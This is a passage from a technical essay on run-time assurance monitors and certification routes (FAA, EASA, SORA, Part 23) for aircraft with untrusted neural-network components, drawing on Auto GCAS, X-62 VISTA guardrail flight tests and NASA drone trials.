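2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb.
3. It compares this path with the terrain, allowing for errors in both.
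4. If waiting any longer would leave too little clearance, the autopilot flies the recovery.

The comparison uses the path of the recovery rather than the path the pilot is flying, so a steep dive at high altitude does not trigger the system. Keeping only the highest point in each band is cautious because it treats a peak slightly to one side as if it were straight ahead.

A fighter needs only one recovery manoeuvre because it has enough thrust to climb steeply. Slower aircraft climb poorly but can turn in less space. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the versions for slower aircraft choose from at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

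Engineers tested the idea for 22 years on a research F-16, which made over 2,500 automatic recoveries with more than 40 pilots. In 1995 the system saved that aircraft from a crash. AFRL and NASA then flew a version meant for production on an F-16D, completing 103 test flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Skoog's test plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, inverted flight, different underwing loads, and smooth and mountainous terrain.

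Testing a rule against hitting the ground requires flying an aircraft toward the ground. The team simulated every run before flying it and measured its safety margin in seconds. A margin of 4 seconds meant that the recovery could start 4 seconds late and the aircraft would still clear the terrain. The first runs over smooth ground had margins of at least 4 seconds. For runs that imitated particular accidents, the team planned to reduce the margin to 3 seconds, then 2, then 1.5, and no lower.

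Seconds are a better measure than metres because an aircraft can take very different amounts of time to lose the same height. At 250 metres per second, it loses 200 metres in less than a second in a 60-degree dive, but takes almost five seconds in a 10-degree dive.

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014, and the F-35 received it in 2019. In May 2016, the system recovered an F-16 whose pilot had lost consciousness, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Hook and Skoog credit it with saving nine lives in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a set of NASA slides from about 2020. The latest figure is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, which Lockheed Martin's chief executive in Israel gave on 2 December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

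Counting saves takes some judgement, because nobody can be sure what the pilot would have done. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three activations on F-22 fighters between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considered only one definite.

The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no controlled flight into terrain in more than eight years after installation. At the 1992–2004 rate of about 2.6 a year, the fleet would have had about 21 in eight years. The comparison is rough because the Air Force fitted later models first and the amount of flying changed. But the difference is large, and it is the best evidence from any of these trials that enforcing a prohibition in flight can save lives.

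### An F-16 pilot who tried to break the limits

Auto GCAS does not intervene until the last moment, then takes full control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a more gradual method on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research into advanced autonomy. The team made five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024 and completed 14 planned tests. A human pilot flew the aircraft, often with instructions to break its limits.

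The Guardrails software is based on control barrier functions, but it blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre instead of searching for the closest safe command. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft now flew the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The closer that manoeuvre would bring the aircraft to a limit, the larger the share of control the backup receives. As an invented example, suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a boundary and the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it. If the backup has an 80 per cent share, the blended command is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, so the aircraft does not roll.

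| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | The measured load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within the limits but bounced gently near them |
| A vertical boundary, or geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed inside |
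| Geofence, altitude floor and load together | Tried repeatedly to break them during a 10-minute test | The boundary and floor held, with slight overshoots in load |

Singletary and colleagues report complete success on the 14 tests, but the measured load exceeded 4 g by a fraction of a g, which breaks the 4-g limit if the limit is read strictly. The guardrails capped the commanded load on the assumption that the actual load would approach the command smoothly, but the real aircraft overshot. The excess did not matter here, and engineers could prevent it by setting the cap lower. If the limit had been the load at which the wings fail, they would have needed the lower cap before the first flight.

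The overshoot shows why flight trials are useful even after a proof. The proof modeled the aircraft as a single point in still air, with its nose always aligned with its direction of travel, and simplified how the controls respond.

In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which the limits did not cover. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow. A fighter that is too slow can stall while staying within every limit on altitude, load and airspace. Test pilots can notice that a limit is missing and recover the aircraft, which is a good reason to look for missing limits while a pilot is still aboard.

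The aircraft bounced near the altitude floor because control shifted back and forth between the pilot, who was pushing down, and the backup, which was pulling up. A stronger response would have reduced the bouncing, but the team deliberately left the pilot some authority. Designers would have less reason to preserve that authority on an aircraft flown by a neural network. The guardrails also began to act quite far from the floor, which would reduce the usable airspace.

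A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a faulty network, because random errors seldom push so persistently toward a boundary. But a network could reverse its commands many times a second, faster than a pilot can move a stick. An AI pilot can fly VISTA, but the Guardrails trial did not use one.

### A drone with several things wrong

NASA tested a wider set of prohibitions on an eight-rotor drone with an ordinary commercial autopilot. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes separate monitors for different hazards. Each monitor recommends one of three responses, and a selection program passes the most urgent recommendation to the autopilot.

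| Hazard | Threshold | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite positioning | 6 satellites, or a 10-metre horizontal error | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost radio link with the pilot | Signal below a set minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Nearby obstacle | Less than 50 feet away | Hover | 3 |

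Another monitor enforced the boundary of the test range. It continuously calculated the path the drone would take if it lost all power and fell, and triggered an immediate landing if that path crossed the boundary. This is stricter than checking only the drone's position, since a drone inside the boundary can still fall outside it.

The team also used a program to estimate the risk to people below. It combined the likelihood of losing control with the harm the falling drone might do, based on how many people were there, whether buildings sheltered them and how hard the drone would hit. A raised risk of losing control could make the drone land if it was over a crowd, but the drone could continue at the same risk over empty ground.

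From August 2021 to July 2022, NASA flew a drone 61 times with its safety system disconnected from the autopilot. The system recorded what it would have done, and engineers checked these records afterwards. They varied the number and combination of hazards to see whether the most urgent response came first. In the next 54 flights, which ended in October 2023, the system's commands controlled the drone.

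NASA simulated most of the danger. The drone flew over an empty field in Virginia, and the buildings and crowds existed only in its database. The team also set an artificial wind of 8 metres per second, so that the software rated a loss of control as at least "probable" without a damaged motor. This let the team test many combinations of conditions safely, but it did not test whether the drone could detect a real building or correctly estimate the risk from a failing motor.

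After each intervention, a pilot took over, flew past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight. Ancel and colleagues set out to test whether the system chose the right response and made the autopilot change mode, not how well the autopilot flew afterwards. A program that could block an unsuitable command never had to do so in flight, so the evidence that it works comes from the laboratory.

The fixed priorities are easy to check, but they can produce poor decisions when two hazards occur together. Suppose the battery estimate falls to 199 seconds while the drone is over a crowd. The low battery triggers an immediate landing, which outranks everything else, so the drone descends towards the people. The test range was a triangle with sides of about 600 metres, so at 5 metres per second the drone could have reached any point on it in two minutes, with more than a minute of battery left.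 Landing at once protects against an overestimate of the remaining battery, but a better rule would weigh that risk against the risk to the crowd.

A similar problem occurs when the drone loses its radio link near a building. Flying to the assigned landing point outranks hovering, so the drone sets off even though it is less than 50 feet from an obstacle. The ranking is based on urgency, regardless of whether the response to one hazard makes another worse.

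### When prohibitions conflict

Guardrails avoided most conflicts by using a backup manoeuvre that respected all its limits at once, but with little margin. In one test, the aircraft reached a bank of 75 degrees. A level turn at bank angle φ produces a load of 1/cos φ, so holding altitude at that bank would need about 3.9 g. With a 4-g limit, the aircraft would have had to descend or exceed the limit at any bank steeper than about 75.5 degrees. Near the altitude floor and the geofence, it could then have run out of permitted manoeuvres.

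NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is a run-time assurance system designed to choose between conflicting prohibitions. It has a separate monitor for each kind of danger, such as terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Hook and Skoog prefer this to a single monitor because several simple systems are more robust and easier to verify, but two monitors can request incompatible manoeuvres.

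Each monitor sends its request together with the consequence it is meant to prevent, and a program called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the most serious consequence. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* classifies a collision with another aircraft as a loss of life, a collision with the ground as a loss of property, and coming too close to other traffic as a behavioural matter. NASA adds that EVAA may sacrifice the drone to avoid a piloted aircraft. People rank the consequences beforehand, so the Moral Compass does no moral reasoning in flight.

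Suppose, with invented figures, that a small aeroplane with nobody aboard is flying up a valley at 30 metres per second. A ridge 900 metres ahead rises 120 metres above the aeroplane. A hillside is 200 metres to the right, and the boundary of its permitted airspace is 60 metres to the left, with low, empty ground beyond. The aeroplane climbs at 3 metres per second and can bank to 30 degrees. Its turning radius at that bank is about 159 metres, so reversing course moves it about 318 metres sideways.

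| Manoeuvre | What happens | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Climb straight ahead | The aeroplane gains 90 metres in 30 seconds and hits the ridge 30 metres below the top | Loss of the aeroplane |
| Turn right | It hits the hillside | Loss of the aeroplane |
| Turn left | It misses the terrain but flies up to 258 metres outside its airspace | Boundary violation |

The terrain monitor requests a left turn, but the boundary monitor requests that the aeroplane stay inside its permitted airspace. If crossing this boundary counts as a behavioural matter, losing the aeroplane is worse, so the Moral Compass gives control to the terrain monitor and the aeroplane turns left. Another function can then bring it back inside the boundary.

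Now suppose a piloted aircraft is so close beyond the boundary that a left turn would cause a collision. Every manoeuvre in the table now has a bad outcome, but two of them destroy only the drone. EVAA also includes a forced landing system, which Hook and Skoog compare to the 2009 airliner landing on the Hudson River. If the valley floor is empty, a controlled landing there may be the best remaining choice. The drone might be wrecked, but it would be less likely to hurt anyone than if it hit a hillside with a road or a house on it. To choose a landing spot, the system needs data on where people are.

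The ranking also depends on what the boundary is for. A boundary around a farmer's field may protect only the neighbour's privacy, while one beside an airport keeps drones away from landing airliners. If engineers gave both the same rank, the aeroplane might cross the airport boundary to avoid crashing. Hazard analysis therefore has to assess the consequence of crossing each boundary, or even each stretch of it.

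A better design would have avoided the choice. The aeroplane needs 40 seconds to climb 120 metres, and it travels 1,200 metres in that time. If it had started to climb that far from the ridge, it could have just cleared the top without leaving its airspace. But the terrain monitor counts the left turn as an escape route, so the rule against unnecessary interference requires it to wait. Each monitor works as intended, yet together they let the aeroplane reach a position from which it must break a prohibition. Giving the terrain monitor the airspace boundary would solve this, but the monitor would be more complicated and would intervene earlier.

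Skoog's team studied monitors that did not share information in this way. Flight tests on a small drone began in May 2017. The drone followed a planned route while separate functions kept it inside a geofence, out of a no-fly zone, and away from the ground and a 600-foot obstacle. Skoog shows control passing between the functions when they conflicted, but does not report the number of runs or a failure rate. The tests therefore show that the arrangement can work, but they are weaker evidence than the VISTA tests of how reliably it works.

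EVAA's later development happened mainly on the ground. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that NASA's team moved from flight tests to simulators in different places during the pandemic. Norris and Warwick's *NASA Tests 'Moral Compass' For Autonomous Aircraft* reported that the final simulator tests were under way and that flights were planned on two HQ-90 drones. The HQ-90 has a wingspan of almost 15 feet and is much closer to a useful delivery aircraft than the first test drone.

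The project has already influenced certification. Hook and Skoog write that ASTM set up the working group behind F3269 to capture the EVAA concept. They also propose a second switch for emergencies, so that the safety monitors can keep working when data quality degrades. This addresses the problem with copying Auto GCAS, which can switch itself off because a pilot can take over.

### From successful trials to a failure rate

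These trials provide good evidence that run-time assurance can work on real aircraft under the conditions tested, but much less evidence about how often it fails. Even if the 14 VISTA tests had been independent samples of normal service, their success would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure in almost one test in five. For 2,500 recoveries without a failure, the figure would be about one in 800. Engineers chose the conditions in both programmes, so neither set of tests is a random sample.

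Experience in service has a similar limit. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. But a record of 12 aircraft saved and none lost would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system works at least 78 per cent of the time. Support for the higher figure has to come from tests and analysis of past accidents, because real emergencies are too rare to confirm it.

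A protection rate of 98 per cent is excellent for an aircraft whose pilot seldom needs help. It would not be enough for the network in the earlier example, which gave a hazardous command once in 1,000 flight hours. The rate of uncorrected hazardous commands would be 20,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The protection would meet that limit only if it missed no more than one hazardous command in a million. To show this, testers would need about 3 million independent encounters without a failure, 1,200 times as many as the research F-16 flew in 22 years.

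## What regulators accept as evidence

No flight programme will produce 3 million independent emergencies, so an applicant has to persuade the authority with other evidence. As of late 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have a general rule that lets a manufacturer put an untrusted network behind a monitor and submit evidence about the monitor alone. Both accept prohibitions as part of a case, but they also ask whether the network performs its function, and EASA asks how the developer trained it.

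### The Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a different basis for certifying software that DO-178C does not fit. According to Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, it consists of three Overarching Properties, and a product counts as safe if the applicant can show that it has all of them:

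- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want the product to do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the negative requirement that behaviour outside the specification must do no harm. Suppose a drone's traffic detector, which should report aircraft within two kilometres, also reports lens flare as traffic. Under DO-178C, reviewers would look for the source of the extra behaviour and remove it. Under innocuity, the behaviour can stay if it is harmless, such as when it only makes the drone slow down for a moment, but not if it might make the drone swerve into a real aircraft. This is close to Cofer's proposal to tolerate unexpected behaviour that cannot make the aircraft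 unsafe.

The Overarching Properties of intent and correctness are still positive requirements. A detector that never reports anything adds no unwanted behaviour, but it fails correctness because it misses every aircraft. A specification made only of prohibitions would fail intent because it would omit what the customer wants the aircraft to do, such as deliver a parcel. An applicant who uses these properties can replace the search for surplus code with a prohibition, but must still state what the component is for and show that it works.

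Innocuity is also hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody can identify the part that the requirements did not call for. Paul and colleagues instead count as a failure condition any behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable effect. Such behaviour can include a wrong answer to a new but ordinary image, even if the network is working as expected. A requirement on the component, or on the equipment that receives its output, must then address each failure condition. If the list of failure conditions is complete, nothing in the network can cause an unacceptable effect.

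The argument depends largely on the list being complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world. Their argument shares this weakness with any list of prohibitions, although their wider definition of a failure condition includes hazards that arise when nothing has broken.

### An AI system that steers on the runway

Paul and colleagues, who work for GE companies, tried the approach on an invented system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The FAA published the study in July 2026 with a notice that it is not FAA policy.

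The aircraft has cameras on its nose and both wings, each feeding a separate channel. In each channel, a filter rejects images unlike the training data, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assume the strictest assurance level, Level A, for two versions of the system, one with a person who can override the autopilot and one with nobody supervising.

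The team identified failure conditions at three levels, and says that the list is representative and not exhaustive.

| Level | The output is lost | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No steering | Incorrect steering |
| Cameras and networks together | No data from any channel | Dangerously misleading data |
| One network | The filter rejects an unfamiliar image, so the network produces nothing | Ordinary noise or a slight tilt, absent from the training data, leads to a wrong estimate |

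The study grades the failures at the top two levels as catastrophic, which makes the filter hard to rely on. A stricter filter blocks more wrong estimates but leaves the aircraft without steering data more often, so blocking a bad output is not a safe default for an aircraft rolling down a runway at speed.

The example requirements mix the two kinds. At the top level, the perception system must compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline during approach and landing. The network must do so whenever it receives an image that has passed the filter. At the level below, where conventional software would have detailed requirements for a programmer, the training data must include every known variation in the images, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the network's output. None of these examples gives a permitted error. A real applicant would have to add one, because otherwise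 a network could meet the requirement to compute an angle even if its answer was wrong by 20 degrees.

To support innocuity, the team added a requirement on the flight management system. It must announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The rule would catch one kind of confusion but leave others alone:

- If the same darkness misleads all three networks in the same way, they agree and the system announces nothing.
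- If two networks agree on a wrong answer and the third is right, the three do not all disagree.
- In the version with nobody supervising, an announcement does not steer the aircraft. Some other trusted function has to take over.

The length of a cycle matters too, and the requirement does not specify it. At 30 cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots covers about 10 metres in ten cycles. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the training images were recorded, it covers about 310 metres.

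The available evidence falls far short of what Level A would require. The network came from an earlier research project, which trained it on about 179,000 images from a flight simulator and tested it on another 26,000. All of them showed one runway, from a camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft. The developers shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels to make the network easier to verify. On the test images, its combined error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. The score adds squared errors in distance and angle, so it does not directly measure the chance of leaving the runway. It also does not measure how the network would perform with a camera on the nose or the left wing.

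Paul and colleagues contribute the structure of the argument and a list of premises that an applicant would have to support, but they do not present their results as proof that the system is safe. One premise is that the people who check the finished network must use a separate data set from the one its developers used, so that neither group can tune its work to the other's images. Another is that the network must be checked both after training and after installation on the aircraft's computer or a suitable stand-in. The study does not specify which tests or proofs would be good enough, and an authority would have to settle that before anyone could certify an aircraft this way.

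### The FAA decides case by case

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) keeps the existing rules and allows new methods only where the old ones prove inadequate. Those rules include a positive requirement, that a system perform its intended function, and a negative one, that it not introduce an unacceptable hazard. The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and calls for different assurance methods for each.

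The FAA conceded in the roadmap that industry had no method for assuring AI. On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, it likewise rules out relying on traditional design assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Meanwhile, the FAA negotiates with individual applicants, using issue papers to record how each will deal with a novel certification question. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes an approved issue paper for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose it because little could go wrong. The pilot decides whether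 to follow the advice, and the software is at Level D, the lowest level that has any objectives.

Even so, Collins had to describe the network's design, the conditions it was meant for, where the training data came from and how the training worked. It also had to supply test results showing that the network was accurate and reliable enough. This is a helpful precedent for showing that a neural network can meet a positive requirement. It is much less helpful for certifying an untrusted autopilot by its boundary, because the protection in Collins's system is a pilot who can ignore bad advice.

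Some people in the industry would like the FAA to give less weight to how a feature is implemented. Ford, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, would verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it is a neural network or conventional software. That is a reasonable aim for the final judgement, but the implementation affects how much behaviour an applicant has to examine, because a neural network's behaviour on the test images is weaker evidence about other images than a traced program's behaviour would be.

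Of the existing standards, ASTM F3269, which covers run-time assurance, comes closest to certifying by prohibition. But ASTM is a private standards body, and its documents become a means of compliance only when an authority accepts them. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have accepted F3269 as generally sufficient for an aircraft with a learned component. An applicant can propose it for a particular project, and the authority can accept it, add conditions or refuse. If the authority accepts it, the applicant must still prove that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function work, and agree with the authority on how much evidence the complex function needs.

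### EASA asks how the model was built

EASA is writing general rules first. It sorts AI by how much the human does. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it can act while a person oversees it, and at Level 3, "advanced automation", it acts with little or no human intervention. (These levels are unrelated to the software levels A to E.) An autonomous aircraft in the sense used here would be Level 3.

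On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers Level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. A network like the one in Have Leash, which was to learn by trial and error, would fall outside that scope even with a safety pilot aboard.

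EASA opened the proposal to public comment for three months. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to add the general framework to the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still moving towards these field-specific requirements in September 2026. EASA also plans generic guidance on acceptable ways to comply. The November proposal is not binding until EASA adopts these texts.

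EASA covers reinforcement learning and Level 3 in a separate document, the third issue of its AI concept paper (EASA, 2026). The agency released the draft on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The paper covers operations in which the human is remote or absent, so it is the text most relevant to autonomous aircraft. It is also the furthest from being law, because a concept paper sets out objectives that EASA may later turn into rules.

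The central idea in all of this work is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to training. The applicant has to show that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting component meets its requirements, copes with new inputs and tolerates disturbances. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what this means in practice under EASA's earlier concept papers:

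- The data must be accurate, complete and correctly labelled, and must represent the conditions of use.
- The applicant must measure performance on independent data and put a numerical bound on how much worse it could be on inputs the network has not seen.
- Records must connect the installed model to the exact data and training run that produced it.
- Converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer must not degrade its behaviour.

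A monitored boundary addresses none of these points. If a geofence stopped the drone at the edge of its field every time, EASA could still ask whether the training images included gliders, who labelled them and how often the network missed one. These questions are sensible because the drone could hit a glider without going near the fence. A second monitor for gliders would help, but it might need its own camera and network, and EASA would then ask the same questions about them.

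EASA (2026) explains AI assurance to other authorities as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared conditions. This is a positive requirement. The declared conditions matter because learned behaviour cannot be traced to written rules. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the opening chapters of the June draft, EASA treats these conditions as a substitute for tracing. Reviewers therefore ask whether an output occurred in conditions for which the applicant has evidence.

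Industry is drafting a standard to accompany these objectives. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, had been working since 2019 on guidelines for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It was aiming to publish them in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

### How much relief a monitor earns

Fenn and colleagues suggested that a learned component could meet Level C if an independent backup met Level A. It is only partly clear whether EASA would agree. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under the earlier concept papers, EASA would at first accept no learned component that included items at Level A or B, which would rule out the GE runway system. Developers also could not claim a lower level for a learned component merely because it was part of a larger system, and the component had to meet its assigned level in full.

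An independent monitor might still influence the level initially assigned to the component. But the applicant would have to justify that influence in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, and the network would still need learning assurance at the assigned level.

EASA allows more explicitly for limits on explainability, meaning how far people can understand why a model gave its answer. Where developers cannot fully explain a network, EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. A monitor is an obvious candidate. It would compensate for the missing explanation, but developers would still need the tests and the records of the data.

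The June draft may go further. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA would allow a reduction of one assurance level for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A special board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a fixed floor. Dropping one level can mean far fewer objectives. In DO-178B, Level D had about half as many as Level C, though the AI objectives are different. However, the applicant would have to show that the system improves safety, and fitting a monitor is not enough in itself, because the operation is no safer than before if the monitor only removes a risk that the network introduced.

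Monitoring adds to the applicant's work in one respect. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, describe supervision of the operating conditions as mandatory under certification guidance. The aircraft has to check in flight that altitude, light and weather match what the network was trained for. This check would have detected that the afternoon light was outside the training conditions of Cofer's taxiing network. It amounts to a prohibition on using the network in conditions the evidence does not cover, and EASA wants both the prohibition and the evidence.

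For Level 3 the essay describes another arrangement, in which an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring a human would otherwise do. This sounds much like run-time assurance. But using a computer for this job raises the same problem of the pilot's unwritten knowledge, and the computer would itself have to be shown to work.

### Containment for drones

Regulators give small drones more credit for a boundary. In Europe and elsewhere, operators whose flights fall between the simplest category and full certification can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by a group of national aviation authorities called JARUS. SORA supports permission for an operation, not approval of a design. The operator estimates the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the method uses those estimates to set how much evidence each safety measure needs.

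One step concerns containment. The drone has an operational volume, where it flies and deals with contingencies, and around this lies a ground risk buffer in case it gets out. The 2019 edition of SORA asked in ordinary cases that no probable failure should take the drone outside the operational volume. Where the surroundings were more sensitive, such as near a crowd, it had three stricter demands:

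1. The drone leaves the operational volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours.
2. No single failure takes it outside the ground risk buffer.
3. If errors in a piece of software could directly take the drone outside the buffer, the developer must follow a standard that the authority considers adequate.

(Version 2.5, from 2024, instead grades containment as low, medium or high.)

Because the third demand includes the word "directly", designers may be able to exempt the autopilot from it by adding an independent device that cuts the motors whenever the drone leaves its operational volume. An autopilot error can then no longer carry the drone beyond the buffer by itself, so the careful development is required of the device and may not be required of the autopilot for this purpose. To take invented figures, if the drone leaves its volume once in 10,000 hours and the device fails one time in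 1,000, the drone would leave the buffer once in ten million hours, provided the two failures do not share a cause.

SORA's containment requirement is the clearest case of a regulator accepting a prohibition in place of knowledge about the untrusted function. However, it covers only escape from the operational volume. A drone that hits a helicopter inside that volume has still complied with containment, and SORA deals with that risk through separate requirements. The relief also depends on being able to end the flight by letting the drone fall, which is tolerable over a buffer whose risk the operator has assessed but unacceptable for an air taxi.

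### Rules about pilots, restated by purpose

Many existing design rules for larger uncrewed aircraft refer to a pilot who is no longer on board. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025), an ASTM white paper, proposes keeping such rules in Part 23, which covers small aeroplanes, and applying the purpose behind each one. The paper's contributors come mostly from companies that build or plan uncrewed aircraft and air taxis, including Wisk, Reliable Robotics and Joby, and NASA also took part.

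Cook and colleagues start from the premise that every rule in Part 23 exists to address a hazard. Removing the pilot changes how a designer deals with the hazard but seldom removes it.

| Existing subject | Purpose | What an uncrewed aircraft could show |
|---|---|---|
| Spins | Avoid a crash caused by a spin | Its controls prevent it from entering one |
| Landing distance | Avoid running off the runway | It lands repeatably within the published distance across its operating limits |
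| A fire extinguisher the pilot can reach | Put out a fire without leaving the controls | It detects and suppresses the fire automatically |
| Vibration | Keep the crew from becoming tired or distracted | It flies acceptably at high speed |

Several of these purposes are prohibitions that were implicit in instructions about pilots. Stating them explicitly lets a designer choose how to meet them, as NASA's researchers did with their crop sprayer. It also means the authority does not have to write a new rulebook. Cook and colleagues believe the present rules can cover many uncrewed aircraft without new rulemaking, though some may need special conditions.

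Cook and colleagues do not suggest that the restated hazards are enough. The applicant must still show that each intended function works throughout the conditions for which the aircraft is approved. Part 23 does not specify a complete list of those functions. Cook and colleagues rely on the operating rules to fill this gap, since an aircraft that cannot do what those rules require will not get permission to fly. The operating rules are an imperfect substitute, because they were also written for pilots and include duties such as vigilance. Cook and colleagues concede that no industry guidelines yet exist for checking the list of functions against all the situations an aircraft could meet.

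The white paper is more convincing on failure rates. Some people have proposed making every permitted rate ten times stricter when the pilot is removed, but Cook and colleagues would redo the hazard assessment. Suppose a failure counts as minor because a pilot can easily deal with it, so the limit is 10⁻³ per hour. Without the pilot it might be catastrophic, for which the limit in their example of a small aircraft is 10⁻⁷. The existing process then tightens the limit for that failure by a factor of 10,000, and doesn't change the limits for failures where the pilot made no difference. This works for every pilot intervention that an analyst wrote down, but misses those that nobody had counted on. Cook and colleagues recommend STPA as one way to look for hazards beyond those caused by failures.

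### What the applicant still has to prove

One way to compare the routes is to ask what evidence about the network the authority would still want if the applicant had a good monitor.

| Route | Standing in late 2026 | Still to be proved about the learned component | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA issue paper | In use, project by project | That it performs its intended function, with evidence on data and training in the Collins case | Open to negotiation |
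| Overarching Properties | Under consideration; the GE study is research | Intent and correctness in full | Help to show innocuity |
| EASA learning assurance | Proposed rules for Levels 1 and 2, a draft concept paper for Level 3 | How the developer built it, and how well it performs on new inputs | Make up for limited explainability |
| SORA containment | In use for drone operations | For containment alone, possibly very little | Keep autopilot errors from carrying the drone past the buffer |
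| Restated Part 23 rules | Industry proposal using existing rules | That every intended function assigned to it works | Serve as the means of preventing a particular hazard |

An applicant has to prove least about the untrusted function when the aircraft can safely do without it, as a small drone can over a buffer. The GE runway system is at the other extreme. If a monitor disconnects its networks at 60 knots, something still has to steer the aircraft. Unless the designer supplies a trusted replacement that can do so, the aircraft's safety depends partly on the networks' ability to find the centreline.
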